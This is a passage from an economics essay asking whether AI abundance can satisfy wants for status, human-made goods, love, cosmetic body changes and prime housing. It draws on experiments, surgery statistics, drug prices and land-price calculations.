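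These participants' choices implied that, on average, they would give up 0.164% of their income to lower the average income by 1%, and 0.259% to make others think they earned 1% more. Bottan and colleagues estimate that being richer matters at most 19.3% as much as looking richer. Without the payment, participants on average chose to look poorer, which suggests that people dislike admitting to these desires.

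The effect of other people's income is much weaker than in the Harvard survey. If the 0.164% rate held for very large changes, people would give up about 29% of their own income to cut everyone else's from $200,000 to $25,000, whereas half of the Harvard respondents gave up 50%. People also differ a great deal, and some would even pay to make others richer, perhaps because richer neighbours mean better public services. Participants wanted others to think well of their grades, but they also preferred a society in which their peers did better.

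### Imas on paying for the human touch

Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, expects such motives to determine what people buy once machines make most things cheaply. In *What will be scarce?*, he predicts that spending and jobs will move to a "relational sector", where part of the value of a good or service comes from the person who provides it. His examples include teachers, nurses, therapists and craftspeople.

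Imas begins with how spending changes as people get richer. He cites an estimate by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri that rising incomes explain over 75% of past shifts between sectors such as farming, manufacturing and services. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth, and the gap was larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education, among other things. Imas adds that Baumol's cost disease would further raise the share spent on human services. But the spending figures do not show that people are paying for human contact, since a rich family may eat out just to avoid cooking.

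Imas thinks relational goods are especially hard to get enough of because people want what others want and cannot have. Imas and Madarász (2023), in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, give a model of this motive. In a simple form, the value of a good to its owner is:

v + a × (w − v)

Here v is the value the owner gets from the good itself, w is what it would be worth to the person who most wants it but cannot have it, and a is the strength of the owner's taste for exclusion. The second term applies only when w is greater than v.

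Suppose Maria values a T-shirt at $10 for itself, Jonas values one at $16 but cannot get it, and a is 0.5. Owning the shirt is then worth $13 to Maria. If a robot makes another for Jonas, hers is worth only $10 to her. Their shirts are now worth $26 in total instead of $13, so abundance has helped, but Maria has lost the $3 of value she got from having what Jonas could not.

In one of their experiments, people said how much they would pay for a specially designed T-shirt. When the experimenters publicly barred a random group from buying it, the rest were willing to pay nearly 50% more. (Imas's essay says the amount roughly doubled.) In another experiment, people offered more for an art print when more of the others might be barred from buying it, but this effect disappeared if they knew that the others wanted it less than they did. This is good evidence that they valued other people's unmet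 desire and not just the print's rarity.

Imas and Graelin Mandel then tested whether AI weakens the effect. People bid on art prints they believed were either one of a kind or one of many. Being the only copy raised the value of human-made art by 44% but AI-generated art by only 21%. On Patel's podcast in June 2026, Imas described a comparison between a single print and one of 500, in which the number of copies made no difference for AI art. Both accounts suggest that people see AI art as something a machine could always make again.

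Other experiments have produced mixed results on whether people will pay more for human work. Columbia Business School reports that participants in a study by Blaine Horton, Michael White and Sheena Iyengar valued art labelled as AI-generated 62% lower than art labelled as human-made, although they generally could not tell the difference. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) gave 654 people the beginning of a short story and told them that either a person or an AI had written it. Readers judged the story more harshly when they thought an AI had written it, but would pay just as much to finish it. The results may differ because a print can be exclusive, whereas reading a story does not stop anyone else from reading it.

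### An economy of status games

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect AI to take over tasks with measurable results. Some humans would direct and check the machines, while others would create things whose "value is anchored in status, human connection, and coordination". The second group would work in a status games economy, earning money partly by helping others stand out.

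In *A world without work?*, Alfano and Maffettone (2025) imagine that everyone owns a machine that makes any good for free. Designer trainers would no longer impress anyone, since anybody could copy them. People who still cared about status would want things that took other people's time to make, and would work to pay for them. So work and even money could survive in a world very close to the one Musk describes.

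The economist Philip Trammell doubts that human services will dominate the economy. He imagines a Mongolian economist centuries ago predicting that people will soon have all the yurts, yogurt and horse transport they want, and will then spend everything on singers. Instead, people invented new things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. AI could similarly draw spending away from human services by producing goods nobody has thought of yet.

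Patel adds that money leaks out of the human economy. When a barista spends some of her wages on goods made by machines, that money doesn't become another worker's wages. Suppose owners of capital spend $100, and everyone spends a share s of their money on human services. As workers hire other workers, total wages come to $100 × s/(1 − s). This is $100 if s is a half, but only about $11 if s is a tenth. Imas agrees that labour's share of income could fall a long way, and says economists lack the data to predict it.

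Asterisk's *After Work, We’ll Have Each Other* answers the question of who would get the jobs with "Relationships, obviously", meaning that people would find relational work through people they know. A shy person with few friends might then lose both company and income.

Imas presents his theory as a reason to expect people will still have work. But the more accurate the theory is, the less plausible it is that AI will satisfy every desire. For example, an artist can charge extra for a single print only if other people want it and go without.

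### Bots, small ponds and the desire for rank

AI could give people an imitation of rank. A game company can match each player against 999 computer opponents and let every player finish first. This may satisfy someone who enjoys winning, but it would not satisfy someone who wants to outrank other people or be noticed by them. Bottan and colleagues found that, for income, the desire to be noticed is stronger than the desire to outrank others. Software could also supply admirers, but they would satisfy only people who do not mind that the admirers are not real.

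A more promising idea is to have many status ladders instead of one. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that a society can best avoid large differences in self-esteem if its members disagree about which qualities matter. For example, a mediocre accountant may be the best tango dancer in town and think dancing matters much more than accountancy.

The optimists' best reply on rank is probably that a society with more free time could support a great many choirs, chess clubs and gardening competitions, giving each person more chances to rank highly in something. If a person's ranks in k activities are unrelated, their best rank will on average be above k/(k + 1) of the other people. That is half of the others with one activity and 90% with nine.

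The arithmetic works only if people care only about the ladder they do best on. If the town respects surgeons more than tango dancers, the ladders are ranked too, and the dancer may still feel like a failure. Nozick also tells of a man who makes 15 of 150 basketball shots in a mountain village where nobody else makes more than one. He thinks he is very good until a professional star arrives. Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, recalls that flying at about the age of ten gave him some status in small-town Wisconsin, where many of his friends had never flown. Now anyone who opens Instagram can see people on private jets. AI could help people find small communities, or show them even more people who are better off than they are.

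Status rankings among people can still matter even if machines outperform everyone. Computers have been able to beat the world chess champion since 1997, and people still care which human is best.

People might also come to care less about rank. Part of its appeal is practical, since others may treat a person better if they think he is rich. High rank matters less when everyone has good medical care and a secure income. In Daoud's notation, this would reduce E, the set of ends, rather than increase M, the means to achieve them. It could work for many people, but AI would then have satisfied them partly by changing what they want.

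### Originals and places

Copies are a good substitute when people want an object for how it looks or what it does. French authorities closed the Lascaux cave to the public in 1963 because visitors were damaging its prehistoric paintings. They opened a replica nearby in 1983, and millions of people have seen it. Robots could make many such replicas, and virtual reality might make some unnecessary. But even an exact copy does not satisfy a visitor who wants to stand where the painters stood.

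People can take turns seeing an original, but only so many can see it each year. The Louvre receives about 9 million visitors a year. At that rate, it would take roughly 900 years for everyone now alive to see the *Mona Lisa* once, and the queue would keep growing because about 130 million people are born each year.

Unique objects become scarce when many people want the same one. Every child's drawing is unique, and a grandmother's wedding ring may be treasured by one family and of little interest to anyone else. If tastes became more varied, more people could have their favourite thing. Thompson hopes that cheap labour will let humans create beautiful buildings again, as in the age of cathedrals. This would create more places worth visiting, but it would not help people who want an object mainly because others do, which is the motive in Imas and Madarász's experiments.

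### Freely given attention and love

Human attention is limited. A podcaster with a million listeners cannot listen to each of them in return. For everyone to have 1,000 followers who each gave them ten minutes a week, the average person would have to spend 10,000 minutes a week following others, which is about 167 of the week's 168 hours.

AI can listen to everyone, and there is evidence that this helps. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2024) found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person. *AI Can Help People Feel Heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024) found that messages written by AI made people feel more heard than messages written by humans, but that people felt less heard once they knew a message came from an AI. Part of what they valued was evidently another person's effort.

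Longer use may be less helpful. Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people who used a chatbot for four weeks, and those who used it most were lonelier and socialised less at the end. Lonely people may use the chatbot more, so this does not show that it made them lonely.

Thompson is sure there will be humanlike sex robots, but he is even more confident that most people will prefer other humans. He expects courtship and its status games to continue, and thinks mass-produced gifts from robots won't impress anyone. He may be underestimating how much tastes can change. People once needed musicians in the room to hear music. Now they mostly listen to recordings, though many still pay for concerts.

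Love poses a further difficulty because people usually want the other person to choose them. A company can train an AI companion to adore every customer, but then its affection doesn't depend on who the customer is. If the company built companions that were free to refuse, some customers would go without. If two men want to marry the same woman and she wants only one of them, no amount of computing power can satisfy all three people without changing what at least one of them wants.

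Optimists can fairly reply that people often lack time for each other because they have to work. The average American worker spends nearly five hours a day working, counting weekends and holidays. If machines did that work, people would have far more attention to give. A son who now sees his elderly mother twice a year could visit every week if he wanted to.

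## Cosmetic medicine and control over the body

Medicine looks like a better candidate for abundance than rank or love, because curing one patient doesn't require anyone else to stay ill. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, makes a detailed case for this in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). His list of what AI could do for the body starts with infectious disease and cancer and goes on to "biological freedom", in which people fully control their weight, appearance and reproduction. Treating disease belongs to the needs reading of abundance. Biological freedom is closer to the any-good reading, and AI could cure cancer without achieving it.

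### Amodei's forecast and its limits

Amodei predicts that what he calls powerful AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years of its arrival. He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, can direct laboratory work and can run as millions of copies. He thought it might arrive as early as 2026. His company, Anthropic, sells AI, so he has an interest in the forecast. He writes that he usually says more about risks, partly because AI companies can sound like propagandists when they list benefits.

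He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress in biology. He thinks these discoveries depend mainly on talent, because the same few people tend to make them and many could have come sooner. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. If AI made such discoveries ten times as often, ten years would bring a century's worth.

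Amodei names five limits on what intelligence can achieve:

- **Speed of the outside world:** cells divide and mice age at their own pace.
- **Data:** physicists with too few measurements cannot choose between theories just by thinking harder.
- **Complexity:** some systems are so chaotic that a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can now.
- **Human constraints:** new treatments have to pass clinical trials, and people may not want to change their habits.
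- **Physical law:** nothing travels faster than light.

Suppose a discovery takes ten years, two of them spent waiting for experiments. If AI made the thinking instant, the discovery would still take two years, only a fivefold gain. To make progress ten times faster, AI would also have to shorten the experiments or run many projects in parallel. Amodei expects some of both, but he is very sceptical that a century of progress could happen in one year.

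He also argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The statistics support this, since the number of patients needed to detect a benefit falls with the square of its size, so a drug with five times the effect needs about a twenty-fifth as many. But however well a drug works, researchers need about 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that affects one person in 1,000. A dying patient may reasonably accept an unmeasured risk of that size, but a healthy person who wants a different chin has much less reason to. Regulators may therefore have to approve treatments for biological freedom more slowly than cures for cancer.

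Amodei has not withdrawn the forecast. In a 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he told Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take a year or two. He also said that growth will come very easily but "distribution of benefits" will not. His follow-up essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, describes the earlier vision as a dream of a civilisation that has already dealt with AI's risks. Anthropic has begun to work with biologists, according to Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026). It is too early to judge the medical predictions, since even a drug that AI designed this year would have to go through trials.

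### Where treatment becomes choice

Philosophers of medicine distinguish therapy from enhancement. Therapy prevents or repairs departures from normal human functioning, while enhancement improves a body that already functions normally. Norman Daniels argued in *Just Health Care* (1985) that societies owe people healthcare because disease reduces their opportunities, an argument that gives therapy a stronger claim on public money than enhancement.

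The paediatricians David Allen and Norman Fost (1990) described two boys whose cases make this distinction look arbitrary. Johnny has too little growth hormone because of a brain tumour. Billy has a normal amount but very short parents. Without treatment, both will grow to about 160 cm. Giving the hormone to Johnny counts as therapy and giving it to Billy counts as enhancement, though both may suffer the same teasing. Daniels could answer that an insurer has to draw a line somewhere, and that doctors can verify a disease more easily than unhappiness. This is a good reason while the hormone is expensive, but there would be little need to ration it if it cost a few cents.

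Several items on Amodei's list go beyond therapy to enhancement. A lifespan of 150 years, which he thinks is possible, would mean less disease but far exceed the human norm. In mental health, he moves from curing depression to helping people who are often drowsy or quick to anger, and then to more frequent experiences of love and beauty. He discusses physical appearance without mentioning illness, and writes that everyone should be able "to choose what they want to become".

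Enhancement can be a need as well as a want. Contraception treats no disease, but many women need it to finish their education or keep a job. Reproductive choices can also involve another person's body, as when a parent selects an embryo for its looks.

**Reconstruction after injury.** A man with severe facial burns needs surgery so that he can close his eyes and eat. Further surgery to make his scars less visible may not improve physical function, but if strangers' stares keep him at home, he needs it to take part in social life. Surgeons' organisations disagree about how to classify scar revision. *Lift Procedures Led Growth as Demand for Restoration Drove Plastic Surgery* shows that the American Society of Plastic Surgeons (ASPS) counts it as reconstructive, but the worldwide survey summarised in AmSpa's *ISAPS Releases 2024 Global Survey Results, Ranks Surgical and Nonsurgical Procedure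 Popularity* (2025) lists it as cosmetic. If the man also asks for a straighter nose than he had before he was burned, that change is enhancement.

**Severe distress about appearance.** People with body dysmorphic disorder cannot stop thinking about a flaw that others barely notice or cannot see. Their need is serious, but surgery rarely meets it. Canice Crerand, William Menard and Katharine Phillips (2010) found that only about 2% of cosmetic procedures on people with the disorder produced a lasting overall improvement in their condition. Talking therapy and some antidepressants work much better. A machine that operated on request would give these patients the surgery they want but usually leave them ill. Surgery may well help people whose distress is not a disorder, such as a boy whose classmates bully him about his ears.

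A woman of 60 who wants the face she had at 45 is asking for an enhancement, because her face is normal for her age. Surgeons told the American Society of Plastic Surgeons that their patients' leading motive in 2025 was "restoration" after changes such as pregnancy, ageing and weight loss. The word makes elective surgery sound like repair, which is partly fair because the woman only wants to look as she once did, but it also implies that every ageing face is damaged. Her wish could become a need if her employer pushes out saleswomen who look old, but enforcing a law against age discrimination would meet that need without surgery.

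### How many people have cosmetic procedures

The International Society of Aesthetic Plastic Surgery (ISAPS) publishes the main global count of cosmetic procedures. Its *New Global Aesthetics Report* (2026) puts the total for 2025 at over 35 million. The most common operations were eyelid surgery, liposuction and breast augmentation. The *New Global Aesthetics Report* (2025) gave a total of almost 38 million for 2024, made up of 17.4 million operations and 20.5 million non-surgical treatments such as Botox injections. The 2024 total was 42.5% higher than in 2020, when the pandemic had closed many clinics.

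The drop in 2025 could reflect saturation or noise. ISAPS estimates the world total from a voluntary survey of surgeons, 2,975 of whom took part for the 2024 figures. ISAPS's *Reports and Press Releases* states that the survey covers only plastic surgeons, so it misses injections by dermatologists and beauty clinics. The true number must be much higher. ASPS's *Interest in Aesthetic Health Remained Consistent Despite Economic Uncertainty in 2024* reports 28.5 million minimally invasive procedures in the United States alone, more such procedures than ISAPS estimates for the whole world.

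Demand for cosmetic surgery in the United States does not appear to have run out. The American Society of Plastic Surgeons reported that cosmetic operations rose by 7% in 2025. Patients aged 66 and over had 24% more procedures than the year before, while those aged 18 to 25 had 9% fewer.

### Prices since 1998

Advocates of abundance often use cosmetic surgery to show that medicine can become cheaper. Patients usually pay for it themselves, so they have a reason to compare prices. In an FEE article, the economist Mark Perry compared US prices between 1998 and 2017. Adjusting his figures for general inflation gives the change in real terms.

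| | Rise in price, 1998–2017 | Change after inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer prices in general | 50.3% | 0% |
| Medical care services | 105.3% | +37% |
| 20 cosmetic procedures, simple average | 34.2% | −11% |
| The same procedures, weighted by how often people had them | 12.6% | −25% |

Human Progress' *What Cosmetic Surgery Innovation Can Teach Us About Healthcare Costs* measures prices in hours of work and also finds that cosmetic procedures have become more affordable. It credits innovation and competition, and contrasts cosmetic surgery with hospitals, which are heavily regulated and subsidized. An economist writing for Econlib finds Perry's figures puzzling because plastic surgery is heavily regulated too. Regulation alone therefore cannot explain the gap, and insurance may explain more of it, since patients with good coverage have little reason to look for a cheaper hospital.

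Even at the larger average rate of decline, 25% every 19 years, a procedure would take about 150 years to become 90% cheaper. The trend also differs by treatment. Facelifts and nose surgery, which take hours of skilled work, rose in price faster than inflation, as Baumol's cost disease would predict. Botox and laser hair removal have become cheaper since 2008, according to NewBeauty. A surgeon told the magazine that his fee had hardly changed, but that the operating room, anaesthesia and supplies had become more expensive. A free robot surgeon would not remove those costs, so robots would also have to do the work of nurses and anaesthetists.

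### Weight-loss drugs

Amodei cites GLP-1 drugs as evidence of how much a simple treatment can achieve. The drugs mimic a gut hormone that helps control blood sugar and reduces appetite. US regulators approved one of them, semaglutide, for type 2 diabetes in 2017 under the name Ozempic, and for weight loss in 2021 as Wegovy. John Wilding and colleagues (2021) gave 1,961 adults who had obesity, or were overweight with a related illness, weekly injections of semaglutide or a placebo. After 68 weeks, those on semaglutide had lost an average of 14.9% of their weight, compared with 2.4% for those on the placebo.

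Wegovy is approved for weight loss in adults with a body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) of at least 30, or at least 27 with a weight-related illness. A man who is 1.80 m tall and weighs 100 kg has an index of 31. If he weighed 75 kg, his index would be 23, which is in the healthy range, but the drug could still help him look leaner. He would then be taking it for his appearance and risking side effects without the medical benefit. In 2024, the American Society of Plastic Surgeons counted over 800,000 aesthetic patients who were taking weight-loss drugs, though many of them may also have needed the drugs for their health.

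The price of the weight-loss drug Wegovy has fallen quickly in the United States. Its list price was about $1,350 a month in early 2025. In November its maker, Novo Nordisk, cut the standard price for people without coverage to $349, and in January 2026 it began selling a pill version from $149 a month. Competition from Eli Lilly and pressure from the government did more to lower the price than any advance in AI. Melissa Barber and colleagues (2024) estimated that companies could sell semaglutide, the active ingredient in Wegovy, profitably for between 89 cents and $4.73 a month, so patents kept the price far above the cost of production. In March 2026 the main patent expired in India, and local companies began to sell cheaper copies.

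About one in eight American adults was already taking a GLP-1 drug in late 2025, according to the health-research organisation KFF, and Gallup reported that adult obesity had fallen from 39.9% in 2022 to 37%. But the World Health Organization expected that by 2030 the drugs would reach fewer than 10% of the people who could benefit. Patients also need to be able to afford the drugs for years, because people in Wilding's trial regained about two-thirds of the lost weight within a year of stopping.

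Weight loss can also create new wants. In 2025, 82% of ASPS's member surgeons received requests for consultations related to GLP-1 drugs, since rapid weight loss can leave loose skin and a hollow face. Thigh lifts rose by 20% and upper body lifts by 22% that year, although ASPS warns that its figures do not show that the drugs caused these increases. In Argentina, Ríos (2026) describes treatments for the "Ozempic" face and body in *Tratamientos y cirugías*. This supports Andreessen's view that people who get one thing they want will soon want another, but medicine can provide tighter skin.

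### Musk's robot surgeons and Caplan's reply

Musk expects robots to make surgery abundant. In November 2025 he said that Tesla's Optimus would be able to perform "any medical procedure" and that this would be available to anyone, according to Becker's *Tesla robot will perform 'superhuman' surgeries, Elon Musk says*. That would include cosmetic procedures such as facelifts. In the *Moonshots* interview, which eWeek's *Elon Musk Predicts Robots Will Be Better Surgeons Than Humans* (2026) dates to 6 January, he predicted that Optimus would outperform the best human surgeons within three years. He added that there would probably be more great robot surgeons than there are surgeons on Earth.

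If Musk is right about the robots' surgical skill, the number needed would not be an obstacle. If all 8 billion people wanted a cosmetic operation every ten years, that would be 800 million operations a year, about 46 times as many as ISAPS counted in 2024. A robot that did five a day for 300 days a year would do 1,500, so about 530,000 robots could meet the demand. Musk talks about building tens of millions. Demand for any one operation, such as a facelift, is also limited because people don't want to repeat it often.

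Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist at New York University, told The Independent that Elon Musk's claim about AI surgeons "is not credible" (*Elon Musk says AI surgeons will be better than humans*). He argued that human bodies vary too much for robots to be programmed accurately, that comparing robots' results with surgeons' will take years, and that some surgery "borders on art", such as plastic surgery and the repair of burns and injuries. He thinks these may be impossible to program for many years.

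The point about programming has weakened because engineers now train robots on examples instead of writing a rule for every case. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University reported in 2025 that a robot trained on videos of surgery had carried out a stage of gallbladder removal on eight organs from dead pigs without human help. Caplan also compared surgery to driving and said robot taxis still could not navigate city streets safely. But Waymo's driverless taxis had been carrying passengers in several American cities for years, with fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers.

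Caplan's argument about comparing results is much stronger. A robot might use a simulator to learn overnight how to perform a facelift, but surgeons would still have to wait five years to see the five-year results. Amodei's first limit, the speed of the outside world, applies here too, because a better robot could not make patients heal or age faster. The argument about art is harder to assess. AI can already draw a face that a patient will like, but that does not mean a robot can produce it from her skin and cartilage.

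### What low prices leave unsolved

Cosmetic surgery would still carry risks if it were free. M. Mark Mofid and colleagues (2017) estimated that as many as one in about 3,000 operations to enlarge the buttocks with the patient's own fat ended in death. Fat injected into the muscle could enter large veins and reach the lungs. Surgeons then learned to inject it above the muscle, and a later survey put the risk at about one in 15,000. Better technique can therefore save lives, and robots might improve it further. But if low prices raised the number of operations tenfold while the risk fell only fivefold, twice as many people would die.

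People can also regret getting exactly what they asked for. A review by Sarah Thornton and colleagues (2024) found regret rates of about 5% to 9% after breast augmentation. Tastes also change. In Britain, BAAPS's *BBL's and Baywatch boobs out?* reports that breast augmentations fell by 8% in 2025, and BAAPS (2026) counts 850 implant removals, 6% more than the year before. *Cirurgia nas pálpebras lidera ranking mundial de plásticas* (Santos, 2026) finds a worldwide preference for natural-looking results. Changing fashions would matter much less if AI made changes to the body easy to reverse, but surgery today leaves scars, and removing an implant does not always restore the earlier shape.

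The case for letting people decide anyway is strong. John Stuart Mill wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that "over his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign". People who choose cosmetic surgery often benefit. Jürgen Margraf, Andrea Meyer and Kristen Lavallee (2013) compared 544 patients with 264 people who had wanted surgery but not had it. Over the following year, the patients reported less anxiety, more satisfaction with life and higher self-esteem. The researchers did not assign surgery at random, so some of the difference may have other causes, but these results give little reason to think that most patients are making a mistake.

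Mill's principle works best when a choice affects only the person who makes it. Appearance is partly relative, and attractiveness was among the goods for which people cared most about being ahead of others in Solnick and Hemenway's survey. Suppose a woman's satisfaction with her looks is:

S = a − r × m

Here a is her own attractiveness on some scale, m is the average among people around her, and r is the weight she gives to comparison, from 0 to 1. A treatment adds 10 points to anyone's attractiveness but costs 5 points in pain and risk. If r is 0.8, her satisfaction, after subtracting that cost, changes as follows:

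| | Nobody else has the treatment | Everyone else has it |
|---|---|---|
| She declines | 0 | −8 |
| She has it | +5 | −3 |

As in Frank's arms races, each woman gains 5 points by having the treatment whatever the others do, but if they all have it, each ends up 3 points worse off than if none had. Better medicine could solve this problem. If pain and risk took away only 1 point, universal treatment would leave everyone 1 point better off. But a woman who declined would still lose 8 points if the others had the treatment, even though her own face had not changed.

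AI may raise the standard even without surgery. In *The AI face*, ASPS describes AI-generated images with poreless skin, near-perfect symmetry and tiny noses, which patients now bring to surgeons as inspiration. ASPS's *Can you trust that transformation?* warns that altered before-and-after photos leave patients unsure whether a result is real. People who compare themselves with such pictures have a higher m in the formula than if they compared themselves with their neighbours. A surgeon who could produce any face in the pictures could match today's images, but software can generate new ones faster than patients can heal.

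Banning cosmetic treatment would hurt people with burn scars and many people who simply dislike their noses. Reducing what people lose by declining treatment would make more sense. Daniel Hamermesh and Jeff Biddle (1994) found that workers whom interviewers rated below average in looks earned about 5% to 10% less than those with average looks. Employers who hired without photographs or video interviews would weaken one practical reason to have surgery. This would not help a woman who wants to be the most beautiful guest at a wedding. A robot surgeon would not help her either if the other guests could use it too.

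## Housing: the promise of a penthouse for everyone

After Elon Musk proposed a universal high income in April 2026, a user on X asked him, "If money means nothing, what determines who gets the penthouse suite?" Musk answered that with AI and robots, "everyone can have a penthouse if they want", because output would be several orders of magnitude higher than today's. According to NDTV's *Elon Musk Envisions A Future Where "Everyone Can Have A Penthouse"*, he added that Iain Banks's Culture novels, which describe a society without scarcity, offer the best picture of that future.

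The user had asked how society would choose between people who want the same home, and Musk replied that it would not have to. His reply applies the any-good reading of abundance to a home, which is partly a building and partly a location.

Pratyush Rai, who runs the company Merlin AI, objected to the cheques themselves. If everyone gets one, he wrote in a post quoted by Fox Business, "everyone's competing for the same houses, land, schools, lifestyle". He is right about land, but robots can build more houses. As with the seaside homes on the imaginary island, bigger cheques raise every bid without adding homes in the best places. With equal cheques, those homes would at least go to the households willing to give up the most for them, instead of the richest.

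Incomes may not be equal, though. Moneywise's *Elon Musk says AI will create so much wealth* quotes Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel's prediction that once machines can fully replace labour, almost everything will eventually belong to whoever was richest when that happened, or to their heirs.

### A specification and a position

"Penthouse" can mean a type of flat that is large, well fitted and high above the ground, perhaps with a terrace. Builders can copy that as often as they like. The word can also mean a position, such as the top floor of a building on a central street with nothing in front of the windows, and only a limited number of homes can have that.

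Earth has enough land overall to give every household a penthouse-sized flat. If 8 billion people lived in households of 2.5, they would need 3.2 billion flats. At a generous 200 square metres each, the flats would have a total floor area of 640,000 square kilometres. Stacked 20 storeys high, they would cover 32,000 square kilometres, slightly more than Belgium, plus space for streets, parks and lifts. Robots could perhaps build all this one day if there were enough energy and materials.

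If a 20-storey tower has one flat per floor, only one household in 20 lives at the top. Building more towers does not change that fraction, and a new tower may block the view from an old one. Every household could live on the top floor only if no home were built above another, as with bungalows, and those homes would not be penthouses.

How much this matters depends on why people want the top floor. Someone who hates hearing footsteps overhead would be just as happy with a thick ceiling. But someone who wants to live higher than everyone else wants a positional good, which no amount of construction can provide for everyone.

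### How much of a home's price is land

In *No Price Like Home* (2017), Knoll, Schularick and Steger collected house prices for 14 rich countries from 1870 to 2012. Adjusted for inflation, prices stayed roughly level until the mid-twentieth century and then rose steeply. To find out why, they looked separately at how much the cost of the structure and the cost of the land had risen.

They had good records of construction costs but few of land prices, so they inferred the price of land from the other figures. Their formula, with land making up half the value of a home, is:

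growth in house prices = (growth in land prices)^0.5 × (growth in construction costs)^0.5

Between 1950 and 2012, average house prices rose to 3.3 times their starting level and construction costs to 1.5 times. Land prices must then have risen to about 7.5 times. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum, so that each part's contribution can be measured, and land's share of the rise is:

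0.5 × ln(7.5) ÷ ln(3.3) ≈ 84%

The estimate for the United States is 89%. The average for all the countries stays between 76% and 92% if land makes up between a quarter and three-quarters of a home's value. In four countries where Knoll and colleagues could find actual land prices, the prices they inferred closely followed the actual ones. But "land" in this calculation means whatever construction costs do not explain, including the value of permission to build. A field can become many times more valuable on the day a council allows houses on it.

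The Federal Housing Finance Agency's *Land Price Appreciation During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024) estimates that land made up 37.0% of the total value of American single-family homes in 2012 and 39.9% in 2022. The average across counties, counting each equally, was only about 20%, because land is cheap in most counties and extremely expensive in a few. *The Price of Residential Land for Counties, ZIP Codes, and Census Tracts* (Davis, Larson and colleagues, 2019) found that land at the centre of the largest metropolitan areas cost more than 25 times as much as land at the centre of small ones.

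Land makes up a smaller share of the price of new homes. The National Association of Home Builders' *Cost of Constructing a Home in 2024* (2025), a survey of builders, found that the finished lot accounted for 13.7% of the average sale price and construction for 64.4%. Builders probably choose places where lots are cheap, and a new structure has not yet lost value through wear.

### What happens if building costs fall by 90%

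Take a $400,000 home whose structure and land are worth $200,000 each, and suppose that robots make the structure 90% cheaper. The effect on the price depends on what happens to the land:

- **Land stays at $200,000:** the home costs $20,000 + $200,000 = $220,000, a fall of 45%.
- **Land rises by 90%, to $380,000:** the home costs $20,000 + $380,000 = $400,000, the same as before.

The second outcome is quite possible. If a town will not allow any more homes and buyers are still willing to pay $400,000 to live there, they will use their savings on construction to outbid each other for plots. The landowner then receives the full $180,000 saved by using robots, without doing anything. A land tax like the one Sam Altman proposed in 2021 could share that gain with everyone else, but it would not increase the number of plots.

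The same method gives different results in different places. The next table shows how far a home's price would fall if everything except land became 90% cheaper, and how much the price of land would have to rise to cancel the fall.

| Land's share of the price | Fall in price if land stays put | Rise in land that would cancel it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (average US county) | 72% | 360% |
| 40% (United States as a whole) | 54% | 135% |
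| 50% | 45% | 90% |
| 71% (Australia in 2010) | 26% | 37% |

Robots would therefore help buyers most where land is already cheap. Altman's scenario of an almost free house goes further than any row of the table because it leaves out the cost of land.

These calculations also assume that each home uses as much land as before. In the formula Knoll and colleagues used, builders can replace land with extra construction (the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 1). If construction becomes 90% cheaper and land prices stay the same, the price of an equally good home falls to √0.1, or about 32%, of what it was. The $400,000 home then costs about $126,000 instead of $220,000. It uses about a third as much land and three times as much construction, which in practice usually means a flat in a taller building. A town that bans tall buildings loses this extra saving.

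### Building robots in 2026

Construction has plenty of room to improve. Fortune (2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that productivity in the American construction industry has fallen by 0.6% a year since 1965, a total loss of about 30%. Over the same period, televisions and computers became far cheaper to make. The contrast could mean that building is unusually hard to automate, or that AI could improve it by an unusually large amount.

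Until recently, the most successful construction robots were small machines that repeated one task. *New construction robots gain traction on jobsites* (Thibault, 2026) reports that this is beginning to change. Bedrock Robotics, one of the new companies, fits excavators with equipment that lets them dig without an operator. By August, firms such as Sundt Construction were using these machines on infrastructure projects (Obando, 2026, *Bedrock Robotics deploys fully autonomous excavators on jobsites*). In October, Bedrock raised another $600 million at a valuation of $4.1 billion (Thibault, 2026, *Bedrock Robotics digs up $600M in new funding*).

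Robots also build homes, though on a small scale. In Salida, Colorado, they are helping to build 106 printed homes on 55 acres (Quirke, *Robots build one of world's largest printed neighbourhoods*, 2026). A printer forms the walls by laying down concrete in layers. Two Californian companies finished Sacramento's first permitted concrete-printed home in 12 days (Quirke, *Concrete home printed in 12 days could set permitting precedent*, 2026). Other companies make parts of houses indoors. Reframe Systems, for example, raised $40 million for its second automated factory (Quirke, *Former Amazon Robotics executives take on house-building*, 2026).

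None of this is close to a 90% fall in costs. Twelve days is very fast, but building quickly doesn't necessarily make a house cheap, and a house also needs a roof, pipes, wiring, windows and a kitchen. If the walls account for a sixth of construction costs, printing them for free would lower the price of the average new American home by about 11%. General-purpose robots that could do the remaining jobs and make the materials would save far more. If they arrive as soon as Musk expects, the industry in 2026 will be a poor guide to building costs in the 2030s.

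### Planning law and the housing shortage

A robot crew would still need permission to build. Suppose a street has 20 plots and local law allows one house on each. Robots could replace every house with a mansion in a fortnight, but the street would still have room for only 20 households. Zoning rules (which specify what owners may build where), height limits and minimum plot sizes all restrict the number of homes in this way. AI could save time by helping applicants fill in forms and officials check them, but faster processing does not help if the law forbids the building.

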